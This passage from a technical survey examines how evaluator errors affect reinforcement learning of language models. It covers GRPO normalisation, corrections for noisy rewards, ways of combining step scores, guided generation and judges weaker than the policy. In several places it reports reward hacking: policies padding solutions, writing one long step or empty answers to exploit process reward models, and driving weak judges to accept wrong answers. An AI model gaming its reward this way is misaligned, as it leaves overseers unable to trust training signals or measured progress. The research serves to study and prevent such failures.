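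The initial error rate did not predict the outcome either. Egashira and colleagues report that a checker with errors on only one side of the true value can cause collapse, while a version with errors on both sides, and so a strictly higher error rate, causes only a plateau. These experiments show that measuring $J$ before training cannot rule out collapse, but they don't show how often real evaluators cause it, because the triggers are artificial and the task is narrow.

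### Which miscalibrations cancel

Much of the miscalibration described in the previous section has no effect on the GRPO update. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The constant cancels when the group mean is subtracted, and the multiplier cancels when the result is divided by the group's standard deviation.

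Evaluator A in the previous section scored right steps 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. If its five scores were the rewards of five solutions in one group, the right solutions would each have an advantage of +0.82 and the wrong ones −1.22, the same as with a perfect evaluator. Evaluator B, whose calibration error was zero, scored everything 0.60, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from its scores.

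The next table distorts the four rewards from the pens problem, where the fourth solution contains 45 ÷ 3 = 16.

| Distortion | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.80, 0.90, 0.20 | +0.69, +0.34, +0.69, −1.71 |
| All scores halved, then raised by 0.1 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.55, 0.20 | +0.69, +0.34, +0.69, −1.71 |
| Every score above 0.7 becomes 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.20 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
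| Every score becomes 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| The fourth solution gains 0.75 for its confident style | 0.90, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | +0.23, −1.61, +0.23, +1.15 |

Halving and shifting the scores has no effect. Overrating every solution to a hard problem by the same amount is therefore harmless here, though it would ruin a decision about how many attempts to make. Saturation, where scores pile up at the top of the scale, erases differences between solutions, and a fully saturated group gives no relative advantage, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes. An error that depends on style is worse because it changes how the solutions rank. In the last row, the wrong solution has the largest advantage and a sound one is strongly penalized.

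A constant error in the step scores cancels out if the trainer rewards a solution with its lowest or average step score. It does not cancel if the trainer adds the scores up, because the error then counts once per step and favours longer solutions.

### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and a trainer knows their rates, it is possible to undo them on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. The *backward correction* replaces each reward $r$ with

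$$\hat r=\frac{r-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

If an evaluator accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. These rewards average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

The *forward correction* requires only the false-alarm rate $\beta$, here 0.2. It weights accepted answers by $\beta$ and rejected answers by $\beta-1$, here −0.8. The average weight is then 0 for right answers and $-J$, here −0.7, for wrong ones, so on average the update points in the same direction as with clean rewards.

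The corrected reward is the original reward shifted and rescaled, so GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they also subtract the average of the other rewards in the group, which removes the shift. Only the rescaling remains, which is why Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The forward correction keeps its shift, but adding a constant to every reward does not change the basic update on average. As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, the shift can matter only through finite groups, clipping and other details of real training.

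Both corrections nevertheless beat uncorrected training and did nearly as well as training with clean rewards. Cai and colleagues tested them on four policies of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with a program checking the final answer. They flipped some of the program's results to produce the 10% and 20% error rates above. Given the algebra, much of the corrections' benefit may have come from the different normalisation.

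In a harder test, the false-alarm rate (right answers rejected) was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the false-acceptance rate was 20% for all of them. Without correction, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. It rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The theory doesn't easily explain the fall, since $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format and right answers were always more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. Something else in the uncorrected setup must have contributed, possibly the group normalisation.

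Outside an experiment, someone has to estimate the rates. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate with appeals, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter judge re-examines a random sample of the answers that the program rejected. Suppose the program accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the judge re-examines 60 of the rejected ones and overturns 10. That implies about 100 false alarms among the 600, so the estimated rate is 100 / (400 + 100), or 20%. A moving average keeps the estimate up to date as the policy changes. The method assumes that the program never accepts a wrong answer and that the judge's rulings are right.

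The next table compares average accuracy on the six benchmarks for different sources of reward, all for whole answers.

| Policy | Untrained | Program only | Judge only | Program with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
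| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Letting the judge overturn rejections made three of the four policies worse than using the program alone did, probably because the judge also passed wrong answers. The judge was more useful for estimating a rate than for deciding individual cases, although the last column also reflects the changed normalisation.

Errors in the estimated rates affect the backward correction more than the forward correction. When the rates supplied to the backward correction were too high, its denominator shrank, the rewards varied more and accuracy fell. The forward correction gave similar results at false-alarm rates from 10% to 30%.

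Cai and colleagues also describe how to apply both corrections to step scores, but their main experiments correct whole-answer scores. To correct step scores, a trainer would need trusted labels on a fresh sample of the policy's own steps, because error rates measured on a benchmark may not hold for them. Neither correction removes errors that depend on style. Cai and colleagues show that such errors add a separate bias to the update, which average error rates cannot capture.

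### When scores are nearly equal

Dividing by the standard deviation gives each problem the same total weight, however small the differences between its scores. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* describes the extreme case. If seven of eight solutions have equal rewards and the eighth has a higher one, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether the difference is 0.001 or 1 (with a standard deviation that divides by seven instead of eight). A single right answer among seven wrong ones produces the same advantages.

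Small differences between solutions' scores are often noise. Suppose an evaluator's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. On a problem where the solutions' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.30, noise makes up about 3% of the variance in the scores. On a problem where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.02, noise makes up about 86%. GRPO gives both problems equal weight, so the second trains the policy mostly on the evaluator's noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in a problem's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the problem's rewards.

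One remedy is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the key difference between GRPO and its variant Dr. GRPO. The gap between right and wrong answers is then $J$. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy. It made little difference on mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards, where there is no noise for the division to enlarge. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of problems, so that a group with tiny differences gets small advantages.

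Scoring errors can severely distort the policy update when a small step reward supplements an outcome reward. When every attempt at a task fails, all the variation in reward comes from the step reward. Normalisation divides by the spread of the rewards, so it enlarges this variation to the usual scale, however little weight the designer gave the step reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studied agents that carry out long tasks and rarely succeed, training collapsed with this division and was stable when only the division was removed.

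### Why an accurate evaluator can teach slowly

Without the division, the updates become too small if an evaluator's scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this problem for scores of whole answers. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores over answers that the current policy is likely to write. Their measure of accuracy depends only on how the evaluator ranks pairs of answers, so an evaluator can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no reward variance.

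The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount provably has a lower bound proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this bound is ten times higher. In a simplified model where the policy has a separate parameter for each answer, training with a perfectly accurate evaluator can provably be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong. Training is faster with the inaccurate evaluator because it gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others.

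To test this, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on general instructions with RLOO, a method that compares each answer with the rest of its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They used a high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its rankings and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between its scores while keeping their order. The sixth model ranked every pair correctly, while the other five ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. But its reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate models.

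After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect. For the first couple of passes, training with some of the imperfect models raised true reward faster than training with the true reward. Accuracy still matters because, with longer training, the gains from these models levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

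Group normalisation changes this result. If the sixth model's differences had all shrunk by the same factor, GRPO would have restored them, and the policy would have learned as fast as from the true reward. But GRPO would also have enlarged any noise in the scores, so the training method determines whether low variance slows learning or adds noise.

The best evaluator also depends on the policy, because the same evaluator's rewards can vary more for one policy than for another. An evaluator that detects only arithmetic slips can help train a policy that often makes them, but it gives the same score every time to a policy that never does, even if that policy's reasoning is poor. Razin and colleagues trained several policies of up to 3 billion parameters with four public reward models, and the reward model that led to the highest true reward differed between policies. One reward model had the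 highest reward variance for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the large gains in its own score did not carry over to the true reward.

Some scoring errors can speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses a simplified policy that chooses among whole answers to one problem. The push towards an answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 0.50 and a reward of 0.6, the best answer has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The average reward is 0.31. The push is 0.50 × 0.29 = 0.145 towards the mediocre answer and only 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007 towards the best one, so the policy may settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. If an evaluator wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0, only the best answer would have a positive push.

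Shang and colleagues found that rewarding partly correct answers can hurt training if the policy is much more likely to write them than fully correct ones, which is common on hard problems. They also devised versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

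### Judge quality and usefulness in training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026) measured both the quality of a judge's verdicts and the results of training on them. The policies answered open-ended questions in medicine and science. A judge checked each whole answer against a list of criteria written for the question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. The judges were a 3-billion-parameter model and gpt-oss-20B. The policies had 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and were trained using GRPO with eight answers per question.

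Policies trained on ratings from 0 to 10 scored higher than those trained on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, but the split between the two judges is more informative than the total.

| Judge | Effect of ratings on the judge's accuracy | Training comparisons won by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model | higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | lower in 4 of 4 settings | 7 of 8 |

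The larger judge was less accurate when it gave ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts, but its ratings were more useful for training. One likely reason is that ratings separate answers that verdicts leave tied. If six of eight answers have the same reward, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and GRPO gives both answers in each tied pair the same advantage. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings, and in seven they also reduced the share of groups where every answer had the same reward.

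Fewer ties cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller judge's ties also fell and the policies trained with it mostly did no better. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of the eight settings, which may have helped. Many of the training gains are small compared with the variation between runs. One of the clearest gains was on a set of research questions, where the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 0.557 to 0.589 with the larger judge.

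Accuracy and usefulness fell together when Zhang and colleagues had the judge assess all the criteria in a single call. The judge became less accurate in seven of eight settings and produced more ties in seven, and the resulting policies did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Stronger language models supplied both the reference verdicts and the final grades in these experiments, so any bias those models share with the judges would not show up in the results.

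## How errors build up over many steps

The rule for combining step scores into a training signal determines which of the evaluator's errors grow as solutions get longer.

### Four ways to combine step scores

Suppose an evaluator scores four solutions to the pens problem. The first is correct, and the second contains the error 45 ÷ 3 = 16. The third contains the same error and adds two true but useless steps, such as "There are 60 pens in total". The fourth is also correct, but the evaluator wrongly gives its second step a score of 0.15.

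| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 | 3.75 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Wrong | 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.70 | 2.80 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Wrong and padded | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.70 | 4.70 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Sound, with a false alarm | 0.95, 0.15, 0.90, 0.95 | 2.95 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The sum gives the padded wrong solution the highest reward, because each useless remark adds 0.95. The product and the minimum avoid this, but under either one a single false alarm puts the fourth solution below the one with a real error. The last score is unaffected by that false alarm, but it depends entirely on one judgement. If the evaluator only checked whether 16 + 4 = 20, it might give the last step of the wrong solution 0.95, the same score as the last step of the sound solution.

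These errors add up over longer solutions. If an evaluator scores every step 0.05 too high, the sum is 0.2 too high for a four-step solution and 2.0 too high for a 40-step one, so the policy can increase its reward by writing more steps. Averaging the scores removes this incentive but also reduces the effect of a real mistake in the solution. A 40-step solution with one step at 0.20 and the rest at 0.95 still averages 0.93.

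The product of the step scores has the opposite bias. Forty sound steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.13, the same as the incorrect solution to the pens problem. A constant error in the step scores also compounds, so if those steps should have scored 0.90, the product is 8.7 times too high.

When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, a constant error of 0.05 in every step score shifts the solution's score by 0.05, however many steps there are, and cancels when GRPO compares solutions. Random errors do not cancel, because a longer solution has more chances for an error to produce a low minimum. If sound steps score 0.90 on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.05, the expected minimum is about 0.85 over four steps and 0.79 over 40.

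### The case for the minimum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding up step rewards is the main cause of reward hacking when a policy is trained with a PRM. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its *return*, the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Returns can therefore get larger as the number of steps grows, and a step can receive a large return just because many high-scoring steps follow it.

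Their method, PURE, credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives later steps zero. In the wrong pens solution, steps 1 to 3 would each have a return of 0.20 and step 4 a return of 0. To get this from ordinary training code, which adds rewards up, PURE first replaces each step score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score. As the constant $T$ approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step keeps its full score and all others drop to zero, so the sum of the new rewards approaches the minimum of the old ones. Cheng and colleagues trained with $T=0.1$.

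In one training example, the policy had to rotate a complex number around a point. It wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of working, some of which were wrong. The PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. When the rewards were summed, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the working steps had returns between −0.17 and −1.24. Training on these returns makes planning more likely and working less likely, so the policy learns to plan without solving the problem. With PURE, all nine returns were negative, and the lowest was at the first wrong step.

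Cheng and colleagues trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The next table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the best checkpoint of each run. In the last column, the policy also received an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems.

| Policy | Untrained | Step scores only | Outcome rewards only | Step scores and some outcome rewards |
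|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as outcome rewards, and training with step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. The 49.3 may be a misprint, since the five scores listed for that run average 48.3. The 53.3 also depends heavily on one small benchmark, the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC competition. Accuracy there was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for outcome rewards, which accounts for 4.5 points of the five-point lead. The leads for the other two policies are smaller but more evenly spread across the benchmarks.

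With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, with or without outcome rewards. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30, well below that of the untrained 7-billion-parameter policy. This is strong evidence against summing raw PRM scores, but weaker evidence for using the minimum in particular, because PURE changes both the size of the returns and which steps receive credit. The main comparison also includes no other rule that limits the size of the returns, such as the average.

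Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When trained on step scores alone, the policy began to exploit the process reward model around training step 270 and eventually gave empty or irrelevant answers. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

The way the trainer computes advantages can also introduce a bias towards a certain number of steps. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the other solutions' average step reward from each step's reward. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have rewards totalling 0.8, a four-step solution ends up with 0.4 and an eight-step solution with 0. The policy learned to write its whole solution as one very long step, which left the PRM no separate steps to check. Subtracting a single baseline from the return, rather than one from every step's reward, avoided this.

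### How false alarms accumulate

A trainer might accept a solution only if every step passes. If the evaluator wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, a sound 30-step solution passes with probability $0.98^{30}$, or 55%. The evaluator therefore rejects 45% of such solutions. To reject only 5%, it would have to wrongly flag only 0.17% of sound steps.

More steps also give the evaluator more chances to reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, which lowers false acceptances. Let $\alpha$ be the false-acceptance rate for steps and $\beta$ the false-alarm rate. For solutions of $n$ steps, where flawed ones contain a single wrong step, the evaluator's $J$ on whole solutions is

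$$J_{\text{solution}}=(1-\beta)^{\,n-1}\,J_{\text{step}}.$$

The next table uses a false-alarm rate of 2% and a false-acceptance rate of 30%, so $J$ is 0.68 for steps.

| Steps | Sound solutions rejected | Flawed solutions accepted | $J$ for whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 28% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 18% | 25% | 0.57 |
| 30 | 45% | 17% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 87% | 4% | 0.09 |

An evaluator that works well on short solutions can therefore be nearly useless on long ones, even if it judges each step just as accurately. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the policy also learns more slowly as $J$ falls.

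Correlated errors change these figures. Suppose the evaluator wrongly flags 20% of sound steps on one problem in ten, perhaps those in geometry, and none on the others. The average is still 2%, but the evaluator rejects 10% of sound 30-step solutions instead of 45%, including nearly all of those to the geometry problems. When the evaluator rejects every solution in a group, GRPO gets no training signal from that problem, so the policy may never improve at geometry. If the false alarms instead depend on a style that only some of the solutions use, training discourages that style.

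When step scores are summed, correlation between their errors makes the total error larger. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 partly offset one another, so their total over 40 steps has a standard deviation of 0.32. If all 40 errors are the same, the standard deviation of the total is 2.0.

### Step scores and whole-answer scores in 14 fields

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether step scoring is also better outside mathematics. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and health. They compared four evaluators, two that scored steps and two that scored whole answers. In each pair, one evaluator only output scores and the other wrote a critique first. In each comparison, all four started from the same base model, which had 14 billion parameters in the main test.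 The evaluators selected among up to 128 solutions per question from an 8-billion-parameter policy, and no policy was trained on their scores.

On mathematics problems, where humans had labeled the steps, the score-only step evaluator selected better solutions than the score-only whole-answer evaluator. Across the 14 fields, where a 70-billion-parameter judge had labeled the steps, the two were about equal. The whole-answer critic was the best of the four evaluators overall, and the step critic was not competitive. The pattern held for solutions from other policy models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.

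Lee and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak results of step scoring. One is that errors accumulate, because a longer solution gives the evaluator more chances to misjudge a step and reject the whole solution. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a step evaluator's score is at least $(\sigma^2-2\gamma)T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $\sigma^2$ reflects the noise in each step's score, and $\gamma$ allows for errors that offset one another. The bound for whole-answer evaluators does not grow with length, but only because the theorem assumes that their noise does not. One would also expect error to grow in proportion to $T$ when step scores are multiplied, but the score-only step evaluator in the experiments used the minimum step score.

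The measurements support the idea that errors build up for both step evaluators when the task is to predict whether an answer is right. As solutions got longer, the step evaluators' F1 fell considerably relative to that of the whole-answer evaluators. For selecting solutions, the evidence is clear only for the step critic. Lee and colleagues correlated the average solution length in each field with each evaluator's gain over a majority vote. The correlation was −0.61 for the step critic and −0.06 for the score-only step evaluator. For the whole-answer evaluators, it was +0.40 with a critique and +0.32 without. These figures are rough because they are based on only 14 fields.

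Another explanation is that step evaluators reject solutions that recover from an early mistake. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, and both step evaluators did poorly at predicting that these answers were right. The whole-answer evaluators did better. They were not just recognising the answers, since their performance fell sharply when the team replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. But the test counts every right answer as a success, so it would penalise a step evaluator for rejecting 45 ÷ 3 = 16 followed by 16 + 4 = 19, where two errors cancel out. That rejection is a mistake if the evaluator is used to select answers, but not if it is used to teach sound reasoning.

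The third explanation is noise in the step labels. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the score-only step evaluator became much worse. The step critic was more robust, but filtering removed many long solutions from its training data. The team kept a critique only if its step verdicts matched the labels, which is harder to achieve over many steps. This filter left 94,156 critiques for the step critic and 171,780 for the whole-answer critic. The step critic may do poorly on long solutions partly because its training data included few of them.

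Lee and colleagues recommend score-only step evaluators for short solutions with clean labels, and whole-answer critics for long solutions or frequent recoveries from errors. PURE's success fits this advice, since its PRM was trained on human labels and scored mathematics solutions. Neither study used step rewards to train a policy on long solutions in fields such as law or medicine.

### When the evaluator guides the writing

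An evaluator can also guide a model while it writes. In one method, the model samples each step with a probability proportional to its own probability for that step times the evaluator's estimate of eventual success. If the estimates are exact, the finished solutions follow the model's own distribution over correct solutions, as if it had written many solutions and discarded the wrong ones. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in the estimates accumulate.

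In their example, a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely, and a string is right if it contains no c. Writing whole strings and discarding the wrong ones is practical only for short strings, because getting a right one takes about 8 attempts on average at 5 letters and about 190,000 at 30. A perfect evaluator would rule out c at every step and leave a and b equally likely. If the evaluator rules out c but overestimates the chance of success by 10% whenever the latest letter is a, the model chooses a with probability 1.1 / 2.1, or 52.4%, at every step.

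The *total variation distance* measures the effect on whole strings. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

| Letters in the string | Expected number of a's, correct and actual | Distance from the right distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 and 52.4 | 0.19 |
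| 1,000 | 500 and 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 and 5,238 | 0.98 |

For small errors, the distance at first grows with the error times the square root of the length. At a length of 10,000 letters, the model almost never writes a string with a typical number of a's, even though the evaluator's estimates are never off by more than 10%. Every string is still correct, so checking the finished strings would not reveal the problem.

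An evaluator can also fail by reacting too late. If it lowers its estimate only one step after a mistake, its scores cannot help choose between candidate steps. In the pens problem, the error 45 ÷ 3 = 16 would lower its estimate only after the model had written step 4. Rohatgi and colleagues show that with such a delay, guided generation can do no better than the unguided model.

Their remedy, VGB, lets the model randomly erase its latest step. At each move, the weight for erasing is the evaluator's estimate for the current partial solution, and the weight for adding a step is the model's probability for that step times the evaluator's estimate for the resulting partial solution. Overestimating a partial solution therefore makes the model more likely both to enter it and to back out of it. In the two-letter example, a move partway through a string would erase the latest letter 51.2% of the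 time if it is an a and 48.8% of the time if it is a b.

These effects cancel exactly in the long run if the algorithm can check finished solutions without error. If the estimates are also off by at most a constant factor, VGB can get as close as desired to the right distribution for solutions of any length. But the number of moves it needs grows roughly with the cube of the length, or the square in an improved version, while ordinary guided generation needs one move per step. Without an exact final check, VGB cannot match the right distribution perfectly, but it still keeps errors from accumulating.

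Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks. On the three-letter task, with trained evaluators and strings of 5 to 10 letters, it stayed closer to the right distribution than ordinary guided generation, and the gap widened as the strings got longer. It found right answers faster on a task where the evaluator's feedback came late, and it combined accuracy and variety better than the alternatives on a bracket-matching task. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the right distribution of lengths better (an error of 70 instead of 92) but was no better on the types of object or the variety of cases. With VGB, the same model also wrote more coherent 32-token sentences without the letter "e". None of these tests used long mathematical solutions, and the practical version of VGB stopped at the first finished output, which the proofs do not cover.

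These results concern generation, and Rohatgi and colleagues did not train a policy on the output. The results matter for training because developers also use guided search to produce solutions for a policy to imitate. A final check can remove wrong answers from such data, but the remaining answers still reflect the evaluator's preferences among right ones. In the two-letter example, a policy that copied the output exactly would write the letter a 52.4% of the time. If the same evaluator guided each new policy and the next one copied the output, the odds of a over b would grow by 10% each round. After ten rounds, the policy would write the letter a 72% of the time, even though every training example was right.

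## What happens when the evaluator is weaker than the policy

A developer who trains the most capable model available has no stronger model to grade it with, so the evaluator must be an older model, a smaller one or a copy of the policy. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and their arguments rest on three claims.

A weaker evaluator may be good enough when checking a step is easier than solving the problem. A reader who sees 45 ÷ 3 = 16 in the pens problem can multiply 3 by 16, get 48 and reject the step without knowing how to solve the whole problem. Naik and colleagues made a similar argument when their smaller judges could find errors in olympiad proofs, given the right instructions. But some errors are much harder to check. To notice that a proof by cases omits a case, a reader has to work out what the cases are, which may be most of the proof.

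Another claim is that the capability gap between the policy and the evaluator determines how badly training fails. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, calls this the *gap account* and attributes it to two earlier papers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy against a weaker judge and concluded that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight success as a function of the capability gap.

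According to the *judge account*, which Wang's results mostly support, the evaluator's own accuracy determines the outcome. If so, a developer can test an evaluator before training and know roughly what to expect. But if the gap account is right, an evaluator that was safe for one policy may be unsafe for a more capable one, or for the same policy later in training.

Most experiments do not distinguish between the accounts. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening the judge further made hacking faster, but a weaker judge is both less accurate and further behind the policy, so either could be the cause. Other work that Wang reviews gives mixed evidence on whether the policy's ability matters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that a 6-billion-parameter policy over-exploited a reward model about as much as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, which suggests that ability matters little. Pan, Bhatia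 and Steinhardt (2022) found that more capable agents exploit badly specified rewards more, sometimes with sudden jumps.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

To separate the accounts, Wang paired policies with judges so that some pairs had similar gaps but different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems after brief training on worked solutions. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a whole solution, without the reference answer, and immediately judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the judge's preference for "yes" over "no". Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, using groups of eight answers, no penalty for drift and two to four runs per pair.

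Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers, and then kept it fixed. If $\alpha_0$ is the false-acceptance rate before training and $\alpha$ the rate later, the depth of hacking is

$$h=\frac{\alpha-\alpha_0}{1-\alpha_0}.$$

A depth of 0 means the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and a depth of 1 means it accepts all of them. In the next table, the later false-acceptance rate and the depth are averages over training steps 101 to 150. Accuracy is on the held-out problems, before training and at step 150.

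| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC before training | False acceptance | Depth of hacking | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.89 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.87 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
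| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.83 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.76 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.76 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |
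| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.70 | 0.54 → 0.91 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.68 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |

Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any pairing, and it fell sharply under the weaker judges. Meanwhile, the judges accepted a growing share of answers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's held-out answers before training and 91% at step 150.

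For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, $J$ at the fixed threshold started at 0.64 (0.80 − 0.16) with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.35 with the 1.5-billion-parameter one. After training, $J$ could be at most 0.53 with the larger judge and 0.01 with the smaller one, even if they accepted every right answer. With $J$ so close to zero, the smaller judge's reward can no longer push the policy towards right answers.

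Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward, using the same settings and two runs each. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so under these settings it could learn something that it did not learn from the judges. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges is not evidence against them. However, its drops to 9% and 2% do count against the judges, because with the answer key it still scored 32% on the original 200 problems after 150 steps.

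Developers would not have seen the problem in the training accuracy. When the larger policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of right answers among its training samples rose from 51% to 74%. Wang compared the policy at step 50 with the original on the held-out problems. Randomly sampled answers had become 23 points more accurate, but the policy's most probable answers had improved by only 3.5 points, which is within chance variation. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured.

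### The gap or the judge

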